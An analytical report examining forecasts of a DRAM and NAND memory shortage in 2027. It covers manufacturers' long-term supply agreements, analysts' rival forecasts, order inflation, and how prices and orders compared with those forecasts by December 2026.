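The agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasters rely on each other. Three days after publishing his own forecast, KB's Kim Dong-won asked the first question on Samsung's July call, including whether the shortage would continue into the next year. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) reports that in October Samsung in turn cited the views of various market research firms to support its forecast of tight supply in 2028. Those firms get much of their information from manufacturers.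 TrendForce's estimate of RDIMM supply in 2027, for example, is based on what manufacturers had told their customers.

In October, SK hynix forecast that cloud companies would spend over 60% more in 2027. This forecast and KB's 60% probably started from the same spending plans, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. SK hynix also said that the electricity supply secured for data centres had more than doubled in a year. This is better evidence of demand, because higher memory prices inflate spending but not electricity supply.

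The manufacturers had a lot to gain from these warnings. Kwak gave his interview just after SK hynix raised $26.5 billion by selling shares in the United States. When Samsung predicted a worse shortage on 30 July, it had signed supply agreements with the five biggest data centre firms and was close to deals with five more large customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026). A customer that expects a worse shortage next year has less reason to hold out for a lower price. By late October SK hynix also needed to reassure worried shareholders, since its shares had fallen just over 50% from their mid-year peak (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

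Still, manufacturers know their own orders and factories better than anyone. That makes them fairly credible on 2027, when nearly all the supply will come from factories that already exist or are close to opening. They know much less about 2030, when demand will depend on whether AI earns enough to pay for the data centres, and supply will depend partly on decisions their competitors haven't made yet. Even their short-term guidance can be wrong. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung shipped more DRAM than it had told investors to expect.

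Customers' deposits are more persuasive than either group's forecasts. Cloud companies want cheap memory, so they have no reason to exaggerate a shortage, yet by mid-2026 they were paying billions of dollars in advance to secure supply. Kwak said customers were signing long contracts because they believed the shortage would last longer (杨, in *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺*). But customers base that belief partly on what manufacturers and analysts say, so the deposits show that buyers are worried but don't prove that they are right.

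### How long-term agreements work

Long-term agreements in the memory business used to run for about a year. They gave manufacturers little protection in a downturn, when customers with full warehouses simply ordered less. The agreements of 2026 usually run for five years and have four main parts:

1. The customer commits to a volume of memory for each year.
2. A "take-or-pay" clause obliges it to pay for that volume even if it no longer wants it.
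3. The price follows the market, often between a floor and a ceiling. A few contracts fix it outright.
4. The customer pays a deposit or provides some other financial guarantee.

Suppose a cloud company commits to buying 100 modules a year at between $60 and $120 each. It pays $120 per module if the market price rises to $200, and $60 if the price falls to $30. If it needs only 70 modules, it still pays for 100. The customer gets a guaranteed supply and some protection from price rises, and the manufacturer gets a minimum income that it can use to justify a new factory.

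By June, Micron had signed 16 supply agreements, most of them running to the end of 2030. Together they covered about 20% of its DRAM capacity and 33% of its NAND capacity. At the lowest prices and volumes the contracts allowed, they would bring in $100 billion. Customers were to provide $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments, including about $18 billion in cash. By 18 November, Micron had 26 agreements and $32 billion in such commitments, according to 권 (2026), in *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*.

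The guaranteed price per bit was probably no more than about two-thirds of the mid-2026 price. Spread over about four and a half years, $100 billion is $22 billion a year, or 13% of the $166 billion a year that Micron was earning at its June rate, but the contracts covered at least 20% of its capacity. Prices could fall by about a third before the floors started to help Micron, although Mehrotra said that even the floor prices would give it higher margins than the best quarter of any earlier boom.

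| | Agreements | Share of output | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Five biggest data centre firms, five more close to signing (July) | 60–70% of future capacity | Upfront payments |
| SK hynix | 14 customers (October) | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Deposits, agreed price range |
| Micron | 26 agreements (November) | Over 75% of 2027 output | Take-or-pay, deposits, some price floors and ceilings |

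Samsung's figures come from TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026). At SK hynix, the practice spread quickly, from around 10 key customers in its July results (StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026)) to 14 in October. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that some of those customers were asking for even longer contracts. Daishin had accurately described such requests in September, before the company made them public.

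The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable. Micron's 75% covers everything it has committed for 2027. Its five-year agreements covered far less than that in June, so the figure probably includes shorter contracts too. SK hynix caused more confusion in October by describing its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) reports that signed agreements covered a little over half of capacity and that customers were still discussing the rest. SK hynix planned to keep about the same share under contract in later years and to use the remainder flexibly as the market changed, so the remainder was not sold in the ordinary sense.

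SK hynix also said that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. The company was explaining why some customers wanted shorter stacks of HBM, so the claim implies that it could fill less than half of its HBM requests. 董's headline applies the claim to memory demand in general, but SK hynix was not estimating demand across the whole market.

SK hynix argued in July that its long-term agreements with customers made a glut unlikely because it was expanding to meet confirmed demand (박 and 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*). That is reasonable for the half of its capacity under contract, but it had no more protection for the rest than in earlier booms. In October the company said it would build the shells of its new factories early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand required, which suggests it took the risk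 of a glut more seriously than its forecast of a shortage until 2030 implied.

Nobody has yet tested these contracts in a downturn. At a conference in Austin on 18 November, the moderator asked Mehrotra what would happen if demand for AI chips fell 10–15% in 2029 and customers threatened to take their future business elsewhere unless Micron released them. He replied that the contracts contained strong obligations and that he did not think customers could get out of them. He is probably right about the law, but a handful of cloud companies buy much of the world's memory, and a manufacturer with half-empty factories might rather renegotiate with them than sue. The deposits and other guarantees limit this risk only in part, since in June they came to 22% of the minimum payments.

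### What the agreements leave for everyone else

If Samsung commits 60–70% of its capacity to contract customers, its other customers must share the remaining 30–40%. How much they lose depends on how much they were buying before. Suppose the contract customers took 51% of Samsung's DRAM output in 2026, equal to the share of HBM and server RDIMMs in the world's DRAM, and that this output grows 22% in 2027, the rate Daishin expected for the industry. Samsung would then make 122 units of DRAM in 2027 for every 100 it made in 2026.

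| Share under contract in 2027 | Left for others, 2026 | Left for others, 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49 | 49 | About 0% |
| 65% | 49 | 43 | −13% |
| 70% | 49 | 37 | −25% |

At the lower end of Samsung's range, other customers would get about as much as before, and at the upper end they would get a quarter less. The table may overstate the loss, because Samsung gave a share of capacity, not of bits. Customers who buy a lot of HBM take up a larger share of capacity than of bits.

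But phone and PC makers would have to compete for the remaining 30–40% with data centre companies that have no contract or need more memory than their contract provides. Samsung said in July that companies developing the most advanced AI models had begun asking to buy memory directly under multi-year contracts. Smaller cloud providers that specialise in AI were also buying many servers, and the makers of those servers needed memory too.

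By October, KB Securities thought Samsung's bookings had exceeded the July range. *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (EconoTimes, 2026) breaks the estimate down into all of Samsung's HBM and 70% of its conventional DRAM and NAND. These figures average 80% only if HBM makes up a third of Samsung's memory output. That share is far too high in bits, so KB was probably measuring wafers or revenue. The 70% figure is more useful to a PC maker, since it means that only 30% of the memory it could use was still available. In late November, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) relayed a report that customers had reserved most of the company's capacity for the next three years.

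Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, made a record operating profit of 89.5 trillion won in the second quarter of 2026, but its mobile and network businesses together lost 0.7 trillion, which it blamed partly on the cost of components. It expected demand from phone and PC makers to weaken as they raised their prices, and data centres to buy more than enough to make up for it. Herbst cites IDC's forecast that phone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026. A fall that large in consumer demand would normally end a memory shortage, but in 2026 it mainly freed chips for servers.

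### Apacer's warning of a 70% fall

C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, warned in late July that DRAM supply could fall 70% in 2027. He expected price rises to slow in the second half of 2026 but shortages to remain severe, especially in DRAM (Han (2026), in *Memory module maker Apacer warns 2027 DRAM supply could fall 70%*).

World DRAM supply will not fall 70%, since output grows in every major forecast. A 70% fall is also implausible for buyers outside data centres as a whole. Daishin forecasts about 22% growth in total output, and TrendForce forecasts 27% for HBM and server DRAM combined, which implies that supply to everyone else would grow about 17%. The two firms may not count the same things, but small differences would not change the conclusion. For the other 49% of DRAM to shrink by 70% while total output grew 22%, HBM and server memory would have to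 grow 110% in one year.

The figure makes more sense as a warning about module makers, whom manufacturers tend to serve last. Manufacturers have to supply customers who have paid deposits, and they have good reason to favor large phone and PC makers that will still be buying millions of chips after the boom. Module makers are also a small part of the market, so a minor change elsewhere can take most of their supply. The next example assumes that they get 5% of all DRAM, the low end of DRAMeXchange's estimate for the spot market, and that total output grows only 14%, as it would if supply outside servers did not grow.

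| Units of DRAM | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM and server RDIMMs | 51 | 68.5 | +34% |
| Phone makers, PC makers and other large buyers | 44 | 44 | 0% |
| Module makers | 5 | 1.5 | −70% |
| Total | 100 | 114 | +14% |

Module makers would lose 70% of their memory if data centres took only 34% more, instead of the 27% more TrendForce expected, while phone and PC makers lost none. If total output grows 22%, data centres would have to take 50% more to have the same effect. Apacer's figure is therefore possible for module makers like itself, but only if supply grows much less than Daishin expected or data centres take much more than TrendForce expected.

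*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that in September Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, another Taiwanese module maker, expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as manufacturers signed more long-term agreements. On the company's earnings call of 2 November, he said that Team Group could not get enough memory under its contracts and had to buy the rest on the spot market for 30–50% more than the contract price. Its contracts evidently gave it much weaker rights than the cloud companies had. Chen expected the worst period to last until the end of June 2027 and did not expect prices to fall at any point that year.

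Yet Team Group's results don't suggest that its supply had already collapsed. Its revenue rose nearly 34% in the third quarter, to a record NT$10.14 billion, while contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 13–18%. Unless it raised its own prices by about a third, it sold more memory than in the previous quarter. Some of that memory may have been stock it had bought earlier at lower prices, which would also help explain why its gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3%. A company holding such stock benefits when customers expect prices to keep rising, so Chen had much the same interest as the manufacturers in predicting a shortage.

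Less of Team Group's memory was also going to consumers. Sales to other businesses made up 64.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 24.6% a year earlier. Chen attributed this to market demand, not a deliberate change of strategy. This shift could leave shops short of RAM even if module makers kept most of their supply. Team Group still planned to open a new plant in the second quarter of 2027, which suggests it did not expect to lose 70% of its chips for long.

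## Counterpoints and rival forecasts

On 15 September 2026, the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES published two opposite forecasts for 2027 within 15 minutes. Han reported that Team Group's general manager expected the shortage to worsen. Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reported that Sigmaintell Consulting, a research firm in Beijing, expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly. Few other forecasters contradicted KB so directly on DRAM, and most other objections were narrower.

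### A narrower gap in 2027

Sigmaintell expected manufacturers to add DRAM capacity and the pattern of demand to shift. It forecast that the memory market would keep growing through 2028 but might shrink in 2029, as new AI applications changed what buyers needed.

The argument about demand is easier to defend than the one about capacity. If DRAM supply grows 22% in 2027, close to Daishin's forecast, demand growth of about 21% would halve the 1.5% shortfall that TrendForce estimated for 2026. With the same supply growth, the gap KB forecasts between demand and supply growth implies that demand will grow about 32%. HBM and server RDIMMs make up roughly half of DRAM bits, so if all other demand stayed flat, demand for these two would have to grow about 41% for total demand to grow 21%, and about 63% for it to grow 32%.

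Even 41% growth is fast, given that MIC expected server shipments to grow about 12% and TrendForce expected somewhat more than 17%. Much of the increase would have to come from more memory in each server. The gap could therefore narrow while the AI boom continued. KB's 63% is probably too high a requirement. It falls a little once the low-power DRAM in Nvidia's servers is considered, because demand for that memory was rising quickly and it is outside the two categories. Sigmaintell may also have started from a wider gap than TrendForce did. Halving a 10% shortfall would require demand to grow by no more than about 16%, which is harder to believe.

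New capacity is less likely to close the gap, because most new factories will deliver little before 2028. China is the main uncertainty. In May, Kyung Kye-hyun, a former head of Samsung's chip business, told a forum of South Korea's National Academy of Engineering that Chinese expansion could raise supply significantly and ease prices in the second half of 2027 if the investment turned into output. SemiMedia added a projection that the world's memory factories could process 6 million wafers a month by then. Notebookcheck attributed the same 6 million to China alone, which can't be right, because that would equal at least 50 lines the size of the one Samsung was adding at Pyeongtaek, and China's CXMT was still a distant fourth in DRAM.

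At the start of 2026, many in the industry expected new factories and weak consumer sales to loosen the market, according to IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026). IDC argued that the market stayed tight because each AI service that goes into use adds permanently to demand, and because manufacturers were deliberately limiting output to protect prices. The second reason fits poorly with SK hynix's factories running around the clock. Manufacturers had probably been cautious about what to build and had little output in reserve. But if IDC is right that they were holding some back, they could release it and ease the shortage faster than factory schedules suggest.

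Han (2026), in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*, reported on 4 August that manufacturers had finished much of the negotiation over their 2027 capacity. This supports KB's claim that late buyers would struggle, but it is weak evidence against Sigmaintell, because buyers who fear a shortage will reserve capacity early whether or not it gets worse.

### The disagreement over NAND flash

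TrendForce agreed with KB that the DRAM shortage would worsen in 2027, but not that the NAND shortage would too. Its *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026), published on 21 July, estimates that NAND supply will fall 4–5% short of demand in 2026 but forecasts a surplus in the second half of 2027.

The next table shows how far apart these forecasts are if supply grows 20% in both cases and 2026 ends with a 4.5% deficit. It simplifies TrendForce's forecast by treating the market as balanced over 2027 as a whole.

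| NAND flash in 2027 | TrendForce | KB |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total demand | About 15% | 30% |
| Share of demand met | 100% | 88% |
| Growth needed in server demand | About 42% | About 80% |

The last row uses TrendForce's estimates that servers account for a little over 40% of NAND demand and phones and notebooks for nearly 40%. It assumes demand from phones and notebooks falls 5% and the rest stays flat. Growth of 80% in one year would require a major change in how data centres store information. Growth of 42% is also high, so TrendForce was not assuming AI demand would collapse.

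TrendForce expected smartphone production to fall 15–20% in 2026 and less steeply in 2027. It expected notebook shipments to fall about 10% in 2026 and slightly in 2027. Module makers had already accumulated more NAND than usual because consumers were buying less. South Korean, American and Japanese manufacturers had little factory space to spare for NAND because they were giving priority to DRAM. They would mostly upgrade existing lines, while Chinese manufacturers would install new equipment and increase their share of the world's NAND bits to nearly 19%. The forecast therefore depends partly on Chinese output, which IDC considered significantly uncertain because of American technology restrictions.

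TrendForce described the expected surplus inconsistently. The subtitle of its paid study *Global Memory Supply-Demand Divergence* (28 July 2026) refers to "NAND Flash Oversupply", but two days later TrendForce predicted only "a more balanced market". It added that a breakthrough in AI agents could absorb some of the new supply. KB based its NAND forecast on SSDs for running AI models, so the two firms disagree mostly about how quickly data centres will buy them.

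Pua Khein-Seng, chief executive of Phison, which makes the controller chips in SSDs, was more pessimistic about supply. He had thought that new investment in NAND would take about two years to reach mass production, but executives at a manufacturer told him it would take four. TechRadar (2026) concluded that the shortage would last until 2030. That doesn't follow, because Pua was talking about money invested in 2026, and the extra supply TrendForce forecast for 2027 comes from upgrades and equipment already on the way. Gartner's objection is stronger. In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, Masters (2026) expected NAND to stay tight through 2027 and DRAM through 2030, but she published this in February, before it was clear how far phone sales had fallen.

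KB's claim about NAND is the least convincing part of its forecast. By late November TrendForce expected NAND prices to fall in 2027, partly because some cloud companies had cut their orders, according to 第一财经's *机构：预估2027年存储器产值增速放缓* (2026). A NAND surplus could also help DRAM buyers a little, since Samsung had already shown at Hwaseong that it could convert an old NAND factory.

### Orders for memory that nobody needs

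Financial News reports that Daishin's Hyungkeun Ryu advised investors to watch whether strong demand signals turn into orders and shipments, because customers overstate their needs when capacity is short.

Buyers inflate demand in two ways. A company that needs 100 modules may order 100 from Samsung and another 100 from SK hynix, planning to cancel the slower order. Or it may order 150 from one supplier because it expects to receive only two-thirds of what it asks for. If every buyer does this, nobody gains, and manufacturers see demand that doesn't exist.

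Suppose factories make 100 modules a quarter and buyers need 110. Each quarter, buyers raise their orders just enough to make up for the share they didn't receive the quarter before.

| Quarter | Modules ordered | Share of orders filled | Share of real need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 121 | 83% | 91% |
| 3 | 133 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 146 | 68% | 91% |
| 5 | 161 | 62% | 91% |

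In the fifth quarter manufacturers fill 62% of orders, close to KB's estimate for late 2025, although the real shortage is still only 9%. If output then rises to 110 modules, buyers find they have enough and stop inflating their orders, which fall by 32%. If they have also built up an extra month's stock and use it over the following quarter, they buy only 73 modules, less than half their fifth-quarter orders, even though memory use has not fallen.

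Something like this happened at the end of 2018, when the server DRAM fill rate jumped from 90% to 120% in three months. If output stayed about the same, customers must have cut their orders by a quarter. The double and triple orders of the pandemic boom disappeared in a similar way.

The best reply is that the new contracts make false orders expensive. A company that must pay for 150 modules won't order 150 in the hope of getting 100. But the contracts can't stop a company from overestimating its needs, and they concentrate any later fall in demand in the sales they don't cover. If contracts fix 65% of sales, the middle of Samsung's range, and total demand drops 10%, sales outside the contracts must fall 29%.

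Real orders can also exceed what buyers use. TrendForce reported in July that a shortage of server CPUs had slowed server assembly, so American cloud companies had accumulated DRAM that they could not yet install. They kept buying because they expected a shortage in 2027. Suppose these companies use 100 units in 2026 but buy 108, storing about four weeks' supply. If their use grows 32% in 2027 and they add nothing more to their stocks, their purchases grow only 22%, which matches the supply growth assumed earlier and would eliminate KB's growth gap for these buyers.

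TrendForce thought buyers would more likely keep adding to their memory stocks, and CPU supply was expected to improve, which would let them install the memory they had stored. Stockpiling therefore makes a shortage in early 2027 more likely, but it also increases the amount of new memory that buyers could later do without.

### Whether cloud companies can keep paying

The cloud companies that were spending more cash than they brought in had to use their savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. TrendForce did not name these companies. Ryu warned that economic uncertainty could reduce spending on AI, and Kyung said that companies might invest less if the returns disappointed them.

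The companies could spend much less than forecast and still buy all the memory available. TrendForce's figures imply that they will spend $433 billion on memory in 2026 and $489 billion on everything else. At late-2026 prices, which for server DDR5 are about 21% above the year's average, buying 27% more memory would cost roughly $665 billion. Total spending would have to rise 25% if other spending stayed the same, or 33% if other spending rose by the 15% that KB's figures imply.

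TrendForce forecast that spending would grow 50%, and KB forecast 60%. Bank of America's more cautious forecast of 35% would still be just enough to pay for the memory. A modest cut in budgets would therefore mainly limit further price increases. If spending grew less than about 25%, buyers would have to delay purchases or pay less, and manufacturers with operating margins near 80% could cut prices sharply to avoid leaving chips unsold. The estimate is rough because it applies the price of server DRAM to all memory, but it suggests that financing threatens KB's profit forecasts more than its forecast of tight supply.

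### What falling share prices show

As memory shares fell in July, investors were asking whether record spending on AI data centres would eventually push the DRAM market back into oversupply, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). South Korean brokers' target price cuts, which Wallstreetcn reported in August, reflected a similar fear.

A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, while KB's supply forecast covered one year. If investors expect a company to earn 100 won a share each year from 2027 to 2029 and 30 won a year after that, and they want a return of 10% a year, they will pay about 474 won for the share. If they now expect profits to fall to 30 won in 2028 instead of 2030, they will pay about 364 won, which is 23% less, although the forecast for 2027 hasn't changed.

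At 364 won, the share costs 3.6 times its 2027 profit, close to the 3.5 and 3.8 that KB calculated for SK hynix and Samsung. Investors could therefore have agreed with KB about a historic shortage in 2027 and still thought its forecast of three record years was wrong. They could also have expected lower profits in 2027 than KB did, and the ratio is consistent with either explanation. Heavy borrowing by South Korean investors probably made the falls larger, since people who borrow to buy shares often have to sell when prices drop.

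Target prices have the same limitation. Analysts often calculate a target by multiplying a year's expected profit by the price-to-earnings ratio they expect. An analyst who lowers that ratio from 5 to 3.5 cuts the target by 30% without changing the forecast of profit or supply. The August cuts show that some brokers trusted the boom less than KB did, but the cuts would be better evidence against KB's shortage forecast if those brokers had also lowered their forecasts of memory prices or shipments for 2027.

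### How buyers adapted

Cloud companies and server makers were already trying to use less memory. Starting in the first half of 2026, some switched from 96- or 128-gigabyte memory modules (RDIMMs) to 32- or 64-gigabyte ones, to save money and to match the CPUs they could get. A server with sixteen 64-gigabyte modules has 1,024 gigabytes of memory, a third less than one with sixteen 96-gigabyte modules.

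That is a large saving for one server, but many servers would have to change to affect the market. If HBM accounts for a quarter of the half of DRAM bits that goes to data centres, server RDIMMs make up about 38% of all DRAM bits. Closing a 9% gap through RDIMMs alone would require cutting their use by about 24%, so roughly seven in ten servers would have to switch from 96-gigabyte modules to 64-gigabyte ones. In July, TrendForce expected shipments of the smaller modules to grow from the third quarter, but it thought this would only slow the decline in their share of total bits. Most of the market was still moving towards larger modules.

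Nvidia made a bigger change by halving the low-power memory in its Vera Rubin modules. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (2026) explains that manufacturers' early plans for 2027 gave Nvidia only about 60% of the low-power DRAM it needed. With half as much in each module, that supply is enough for about 20% more modules than planned. TrendForce warned against reading the change as a sign of weaker demand, since Nvidia would still buy all the memory it could get.

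This is true of Nvidia's purchases but not of its unmet demand. Nvidia lacked 40% of the memory it wanted under the old design, but under the new one it has enough for its original number of modules, with some left over. Estimates of a shortage can therefore shrink without new supply when buyers change their designs. The smaller modules may perform worse, in which case Nvidia or its customers would want the memory back once they could get it.

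Long-term agreements slowed the average price increase without easing the shortage. If half of the memory sold had a fixed price, prices for the other half would have to rise 26–36% to produce the 13–18% average increase that TrendForce forecast for server DRAM in the third quarter. TrendForce expected most of the increase to come from buyers without long-term agreements and from purchases beyond the agreed volumes. It also expected server DRAM prices to rise every quarter through the second half of 2027, though more slowly. Price caps may even prolong the shortage a little, because buyers who pay less have less reason to economise.

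Consumers responded mainly by not buying devices, which freed memory for servers. Further falls in sales would help close the DRAM gap, but TrendForce expected smaller declines by 2027, which would free less additional memory. Phone makers also looked for other suppliers, and Wallstreetcn reported in August that Apple had approached CXMT.

### Framework's cheaper memory

When TechRadar reported KB's forecast on 10 September, it also included what it called a "glimmer of good news". Framework, an American company that sells repairable laptops, had cut the price of some memory for its Laptop 13 Pro two days earlier. The laptop uses LPCAMM2, a replaceable module made with low-power DRAM.

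The cut followed a much larger increase. In July, Framework's supplier more than doubled its price, when Framework had expected a rise of at most a few tens of per cent. Framework raised the price of a 32-gigabyte module from $439 to $800 and of a 64-gigabyte module from $849 to $1,600, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight*. It didn't have enough of the larger modules, so it gave some customers who had ordered 64 gigabytes only 32, at the 32-gigabyte price.

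In September, Framework found a limited quantity of cheaper Micron modules. Its chief executive, Nirav Patel, explains in *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (2026) that the company refunded the difference to customers who had paid the July price and reduced the price of many pending orders. The new modules still cost the company more than those it had bought before the laptop's launch. On 29 September it received a second shipment at the same price and extended the reduction to all remaining orders.

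Framework's September purchase has little bearing on supply in 2027. Framework is a small buyer, the module is unusual, and the company warned that prices would rise again if it couldn't find more at that price. In July it had described memory prices as rising gradually overall, "but with a bounciness on specific parts and brands", which fits the September discount. The purchase does show that a small company could still find memory from one of the big three manufacturers in the same month that KB warned supplies for sale might run out in 2027.

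Framework's other memory was getting more expensive. On the day it announced the second cheap shipment, it raised prices on some prebuilt laptops with ordinary DDR5 because it had used up the cheaper memory it bought earlier. On 6 November it also raised the price of most DDR5 modules. It had kept those prices stable for several months by selling old stock, so customers saw the increase well after suppliers had begun charging more.

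## How the forecasts compared with prices and orders by December 2026

KB and Daishin forecast the whole of 2027, so nobody could prove them right or wrong by December 2026. But a market heading for a historic shortage should already look tight a few months beforehand, with contract prices still rising, most of the next year's output reserved by big customers, and manufacturers rationing the rest. From October to early December, DRAM broadly met all three conditions, while the NAND flash market was loosening.

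### Orders and rationing

In October, KB estimated that customers had booked about 80% of Samsung's planned 2027 output, and Kim Dong-won added that the big cloud companies were still competing for the other 20% (Moon, 2026, *Samsung's 2027 memory output already 80% booked*). KB was assessing its own forecast and had a share recommendation to defend. Samsung's shares had fallen 19%, according to 이데일리's *삼성전자 19% 급락했지만…"내년 이익 성장 이미 확보* (2026), and Kim argued that the contracts had already secured the company's profit growth for 2027.

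The estimate is still believable because Micron had committed over 75% of its 2027 output. Phone makers were also seeking contracts. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) linked to a report, originally from Maeil Business Newspaper, that Apple was close to a multi-year DRAM agreement with Samsung starting in 2027. A customer as large as Apple would probably not need such an agreement if it expected memory to be easy to find.

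*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported on 27 October that manufacturers were still restricting shipments. Unnamed industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. That forecast cannot have been right for total output, because even with prices rising 15% in a quarter, a 30% fall in shipments would cut DRAM revenue by about a fifth, and forecasters expected revenue to grow strongly.

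The figure makes more sense for customers without long-term agreements. In the earlier example, they received 49 of every 100 units of DRAM that Samsung made in 2026, and Samsung's output grew to 122 units in 2027. They would lose 30% of their supply if the agreements covered 72% of the 2027 output, and 50% if the agreements covered 80%, which was KB's estimate of coverage. The match is partly a coincidence, because KB's 80% also includes NAND. The loss would also be smaller if customers like Apple signed agreements, since they would no longer compete for the remaining supply.

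### DRAM prices

At an event in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and more slowly in each half of 2027. The table compounds the lowest and highest figures for each quarter.

| Quarter | Forecast rise | Price on the lowest path | Price on the highest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 100 | 100 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 105 | 110 |
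| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 108 | 119 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 108 | 125 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 108 | 131 |

DRAM would therefore cost 8–31% more at the end of 2027 than in the last quarter of 2026, or about 19% more at the midpoints. In August, TrendForce had expected server DDR5 prices to rise only 3–8% in the fourth quarter of 2026. The two forecasts cover different products, but they suggest prices were holding up at least as well as TrendForce had expected before KB's note.

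Han described the fourth-quarter slowdown as sharp, which is fair compared with the first half of 2026, but percentages make it look sharper than it was. Contract prices in the third quarter were about five times their level a year earlier, so a further rise of 12.5% added more than 60% of that year-earlier price in three months.

The early increases also raise the average price for 2027, so buyers could pay much more that year even as price growth slows. At the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly figures, the price in the last quarter of 2026 is about 27% above the average for the year. The average for 2027 would then be about 45% above the average for 2026, even though prices rise only 19% during 2027.

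KB's October profit forecast looks reasonable on this price path. KB expected Samsung's operating profit to rise 51%, from 367 trillion won in 2026 to 555 trillion in 2027. Quarterly profits would have to average 29% more than the 107.4 trillion won that Samsung reported for the third quarter. At the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges, the average price of conventional DRAM in 2027 would be about 28% higher than in that quarter. KB also expected Samsung's average HBM price to rise 100–150%, somewhat more than the 70–140% that TrendForce had forecast for HBM in August. Any growth in volume would add to profit, while falling NAND prices would reduce it.

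TrendForce forecast a 2027 price for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $864 to $1,584 for a 36-gigabyte stack. With a range that wide, buyers were still very unsure what they would pay a few weeks before the year began.

Counterpoint Research expected smaller increases through the first quarter of 2027 and stable prices from around the middle of the year. If prices followed TrendForce's path until June and then stayed flat, they would end the year 8–19% higher. Neither firm expected DRAM to get cheaper in 2027.

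Shop prices appear to have risen faster than contract prices. The average 32GB DDR5 kit cost about $675 in the United States in late November and was still getting more expensive, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). PCGamesN had put a similar kit at well over $400 in August. The two sites may not have tracked the same products, but a faster rise in shops is plausible because module makers were paying more than the contract price for some chips and running out of older, cheaper stock.

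### The cuts in Chinese orders

Some Chinese cloud companies began to reduce their orders in the fourth quarter, which tested KB's forecast. Early in the quarter, they cut server DRAM purchases outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly bought what became available, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *TrendForce знизила прогноз виручки ринку пам'яті на 2027 рік* (2026), a Ukrainian account of TrendForce's findings. Around the middle of the quarter, Chinese companies also cut their 2027 orders for data-centre SSDs, but this time the extra North American orders did not make up the difference.

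If most unfilled orders for DRAM had been duplicates, manufacturers would have struggled to resell the memory at several times its 2025 price. The quick sale suggests that at least some buyers were short of memory. They may not have needed it immediately, though, because American companies had been storing memory since the summer. A larger cut would also have been harder to absorb.

The Chinese companies had too few GPUs and large stocks of memory, and were competing fiercely on token prices, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). A company that can't get GPUs for a new data centre has little reason to buy the SSDs that go with them.

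NAND supply was growing quickly at the same time. TrendForce expected the industry's capital expenditure to rise 26.7% to $29.9 billion in 2027, and its output, measured in bits, to grow 25–30%. Phone and PC makers planned to fit less storage in each device to control costs. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reported that YMTC, a large Chinese NAND manufacturer, had slightly reduced its expansion plans but that most suppliers were still investing.

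Spot prices for NAND fell by more than 20% as distributors tried to clear stock. TechSpot cited Bank of America figures that put 512-gigabit NAND, sold in wafer form, at $14.30, as much as 32% less than in the previous quarter. The 1-terabit version fell 19% to $24.90. Contract prices were still rising, by a forecast 8–13% in the fourth quarter. But TrendForce expected them to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and to fall for every type of NAND product from the second quarter. In July, it had not expected the market to loosen until the second half of 2027.

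KB's claim that NAND demand would outgrow supply by more than 10 percentage points looks less likely. If supply grows 25–30%, demand would have to grow by more than 35–40%, in a year when Chinese cloud companies were buying fewer SSDs and device makers were economising on storage.

### Lower forecasts of memory revenue

On 25 November, TrendForce cut its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1.153 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND, as IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports. It still forecast growth of 69% for DRAM and 29% for NAND. TrendForce expected DRAM supply to stay tight throughout 2027, but price increases to shrink each quarter and perhaps stop in the second half.

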